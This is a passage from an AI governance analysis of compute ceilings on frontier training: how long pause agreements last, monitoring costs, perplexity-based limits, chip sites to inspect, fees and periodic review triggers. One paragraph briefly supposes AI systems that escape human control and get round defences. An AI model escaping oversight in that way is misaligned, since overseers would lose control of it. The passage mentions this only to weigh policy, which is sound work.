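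Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. In the example, the number of entrants would grow from 25 to 44 after five years and 47 after seven, so there would be many more entrants when negotiators reconsidered the limit than when they set it.

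An agreement may not last that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. More chips would let a country that secretly resumed work catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost to both sides after 18.9 months.

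Halving the cost of monitoring in that model extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests and on compute doubling every six months, so they are not predictions. Still, on these assumptions, the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, would need much cheaper monitoring or a slower build-up of chips.

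In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, as quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain score on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and possibly on other measures, until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms would bring developers to such a limit sooner, so nobody would have to lower it as algorithms improved. But Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, which makes simple comparisons of their scores misleading. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the idea would help, but less than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could manipulate the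 score.

### More sites to monitor

Inspectors have to cover every site with enough chips to exceed the ceiling, whether or not its owner trains large models. Cheaper hardware increases the number of such sites. If a company replaces 3,200 H100s with chips that offer ten times the performance per dollar, it gets the equivalent of 32,000 H100s for the same money, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Its data centre now needs monitoring, even if the company only uses it to serve customers. Lowering the ceiling also increases the number of sites inspectors have to cover, even if no one buys new chips.

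*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If each were as fast as an H100, they could fill about 630 sites of 32,000 chips. With a ceiling of 10^25, the same chips could fill 6,300 sites large enough to reach it in 90 days. The actual number of sites is much lower in both cases because many chips are in far larger data centres, but the tenfold difference shows how much a lower ceiling can add to inspectors' work.

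Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could still track new chips and supervise known sites under a low threshold, though at greater cost because more actors could break the rules. New chips are relatively easy to track because a handful of companies make them and their main components. Locating all existing chips is harder and is the first of these tasks to become impractical as the threshold falls. Scher and colleagues would therefore bar countries from spreading chips over too many places to monitor, and let the agreement's technical body order countries to consolidate them.

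Suppose each contestant uses one site and supervising a site costs $20 million a year. Supervision would then cost $500 million a year with 25 contestants and $900 million with 45. If a fee kept the number of contestants at 25, the revenue from one round of training runs would pay for more than eight years of supervision.

### Preparing for wide access

Some researchers have less confidence in limits of any kind. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting what AI can do becomes less feasible as smaller actors become able to train advanced systems, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. On this view, societies should prepare to live with dangerous capabilities by discouraging harmful use, blocking attacks and limiting the damage from those that succeed. A ceiling would still delay these capabilities, but the delay would be wasted unless governments used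 it to build defences.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz write that leading developers usually discover a dangerous capability first and could use their better models to build defences before others catch up, for example by finding and repairing software flaws. A ceiling makes this harder in one respect. When everyone trains with the same compute, the leader's head start may be only the four to seven months that rivals need to learn its methods. The dangerous capability should arrive later, but defenders may have less time between its discovery and its spread.

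Scher and colleagues reply that defence will sometimes fail. Attack may be much cheaper than protection, as with biological weapons, and attackers may have a temporary advantage even where defenders can eventually win. *Small models, big threats* (2026) adds that organisations may lack the money and skilled staff to put available defences in place. However, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that wider access to AI can also strengthen defences against misuse.

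The reply is strongest for systems that escape human control, since better locks and vaccines would do little against a system that can find ways round them. It is weaker for ordinary cybercrime, where each repaired flaw is a lasting gain. A government that fears both has reason to hold the ceiling and fund defences, and the fee would bring in money for those defences without raising the limit on capability.

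### A procedure for periodic review

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act lets regulators update its compute threshold but contains no automatic formula for doing so. An authority running a ceiling could instead commit in advance to collecting certain figures and to deciding whether to hold, move or charge for the ceiling when those figures reach a stated level. The triggers below are rules of thumb based on the example.

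| What to collect | How often | What should trigger a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a capped run, from contract rents and chip purchases | Every three months | Half the price at the last decision, two quarters in a row |
| Organisations that have completed their own capped run | Every six months | 50% more than at the last decision |
| Catch-up lag, measured with private tests | Every three months | Half or double the earlier lag |
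| Abilities of the best models trained at the ceiling | Every six months and before each major release | A match for what a run ten times larger could have achieved when the ceiling was set |
| Spending on research computing | Every year | Faster growth than before the ceiling |
| Sites able to complete a capped run in 90 days | Every six months | More sites than inspectors can cover |

Requiring two quarters in a row prevents a decision based on a brief swing in rents like those in 2026. On the central trend, the price trigger is met after about 21 months, when there are 33 contestants, and the contestant trigger after about three years, when there are 38.

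Each trigger calls for a different response:

1. If the run gets cheaper or the field grows, adjust the fee or the number of licences and leave the ceiling alone.
2. Check the catch-up lag before charging anything. If open models cut the prize to $2.5 billion, only 11 contestants remain after the price fall, and a $171 million fee would reduce them to six.
3. If models improve at a fixed amount of compute, consider research limits first and a lower ceiling second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates this kind of progress from reductions in the compute needed to match an older model, and the authority should track both.
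4. If research spending speeds up, consider a cap on research compute.
5. If there are too many sites to inspect, consolidate chips or hire inspectors before lowering the ceiling.
6. Raise the ceiling only when the agreed safety conditions are met, and in small steps.

Evidence of a dangerous capability should lead to an immediate decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends acting once a capability has been demonstrated, without waiting for it to spread, and planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.
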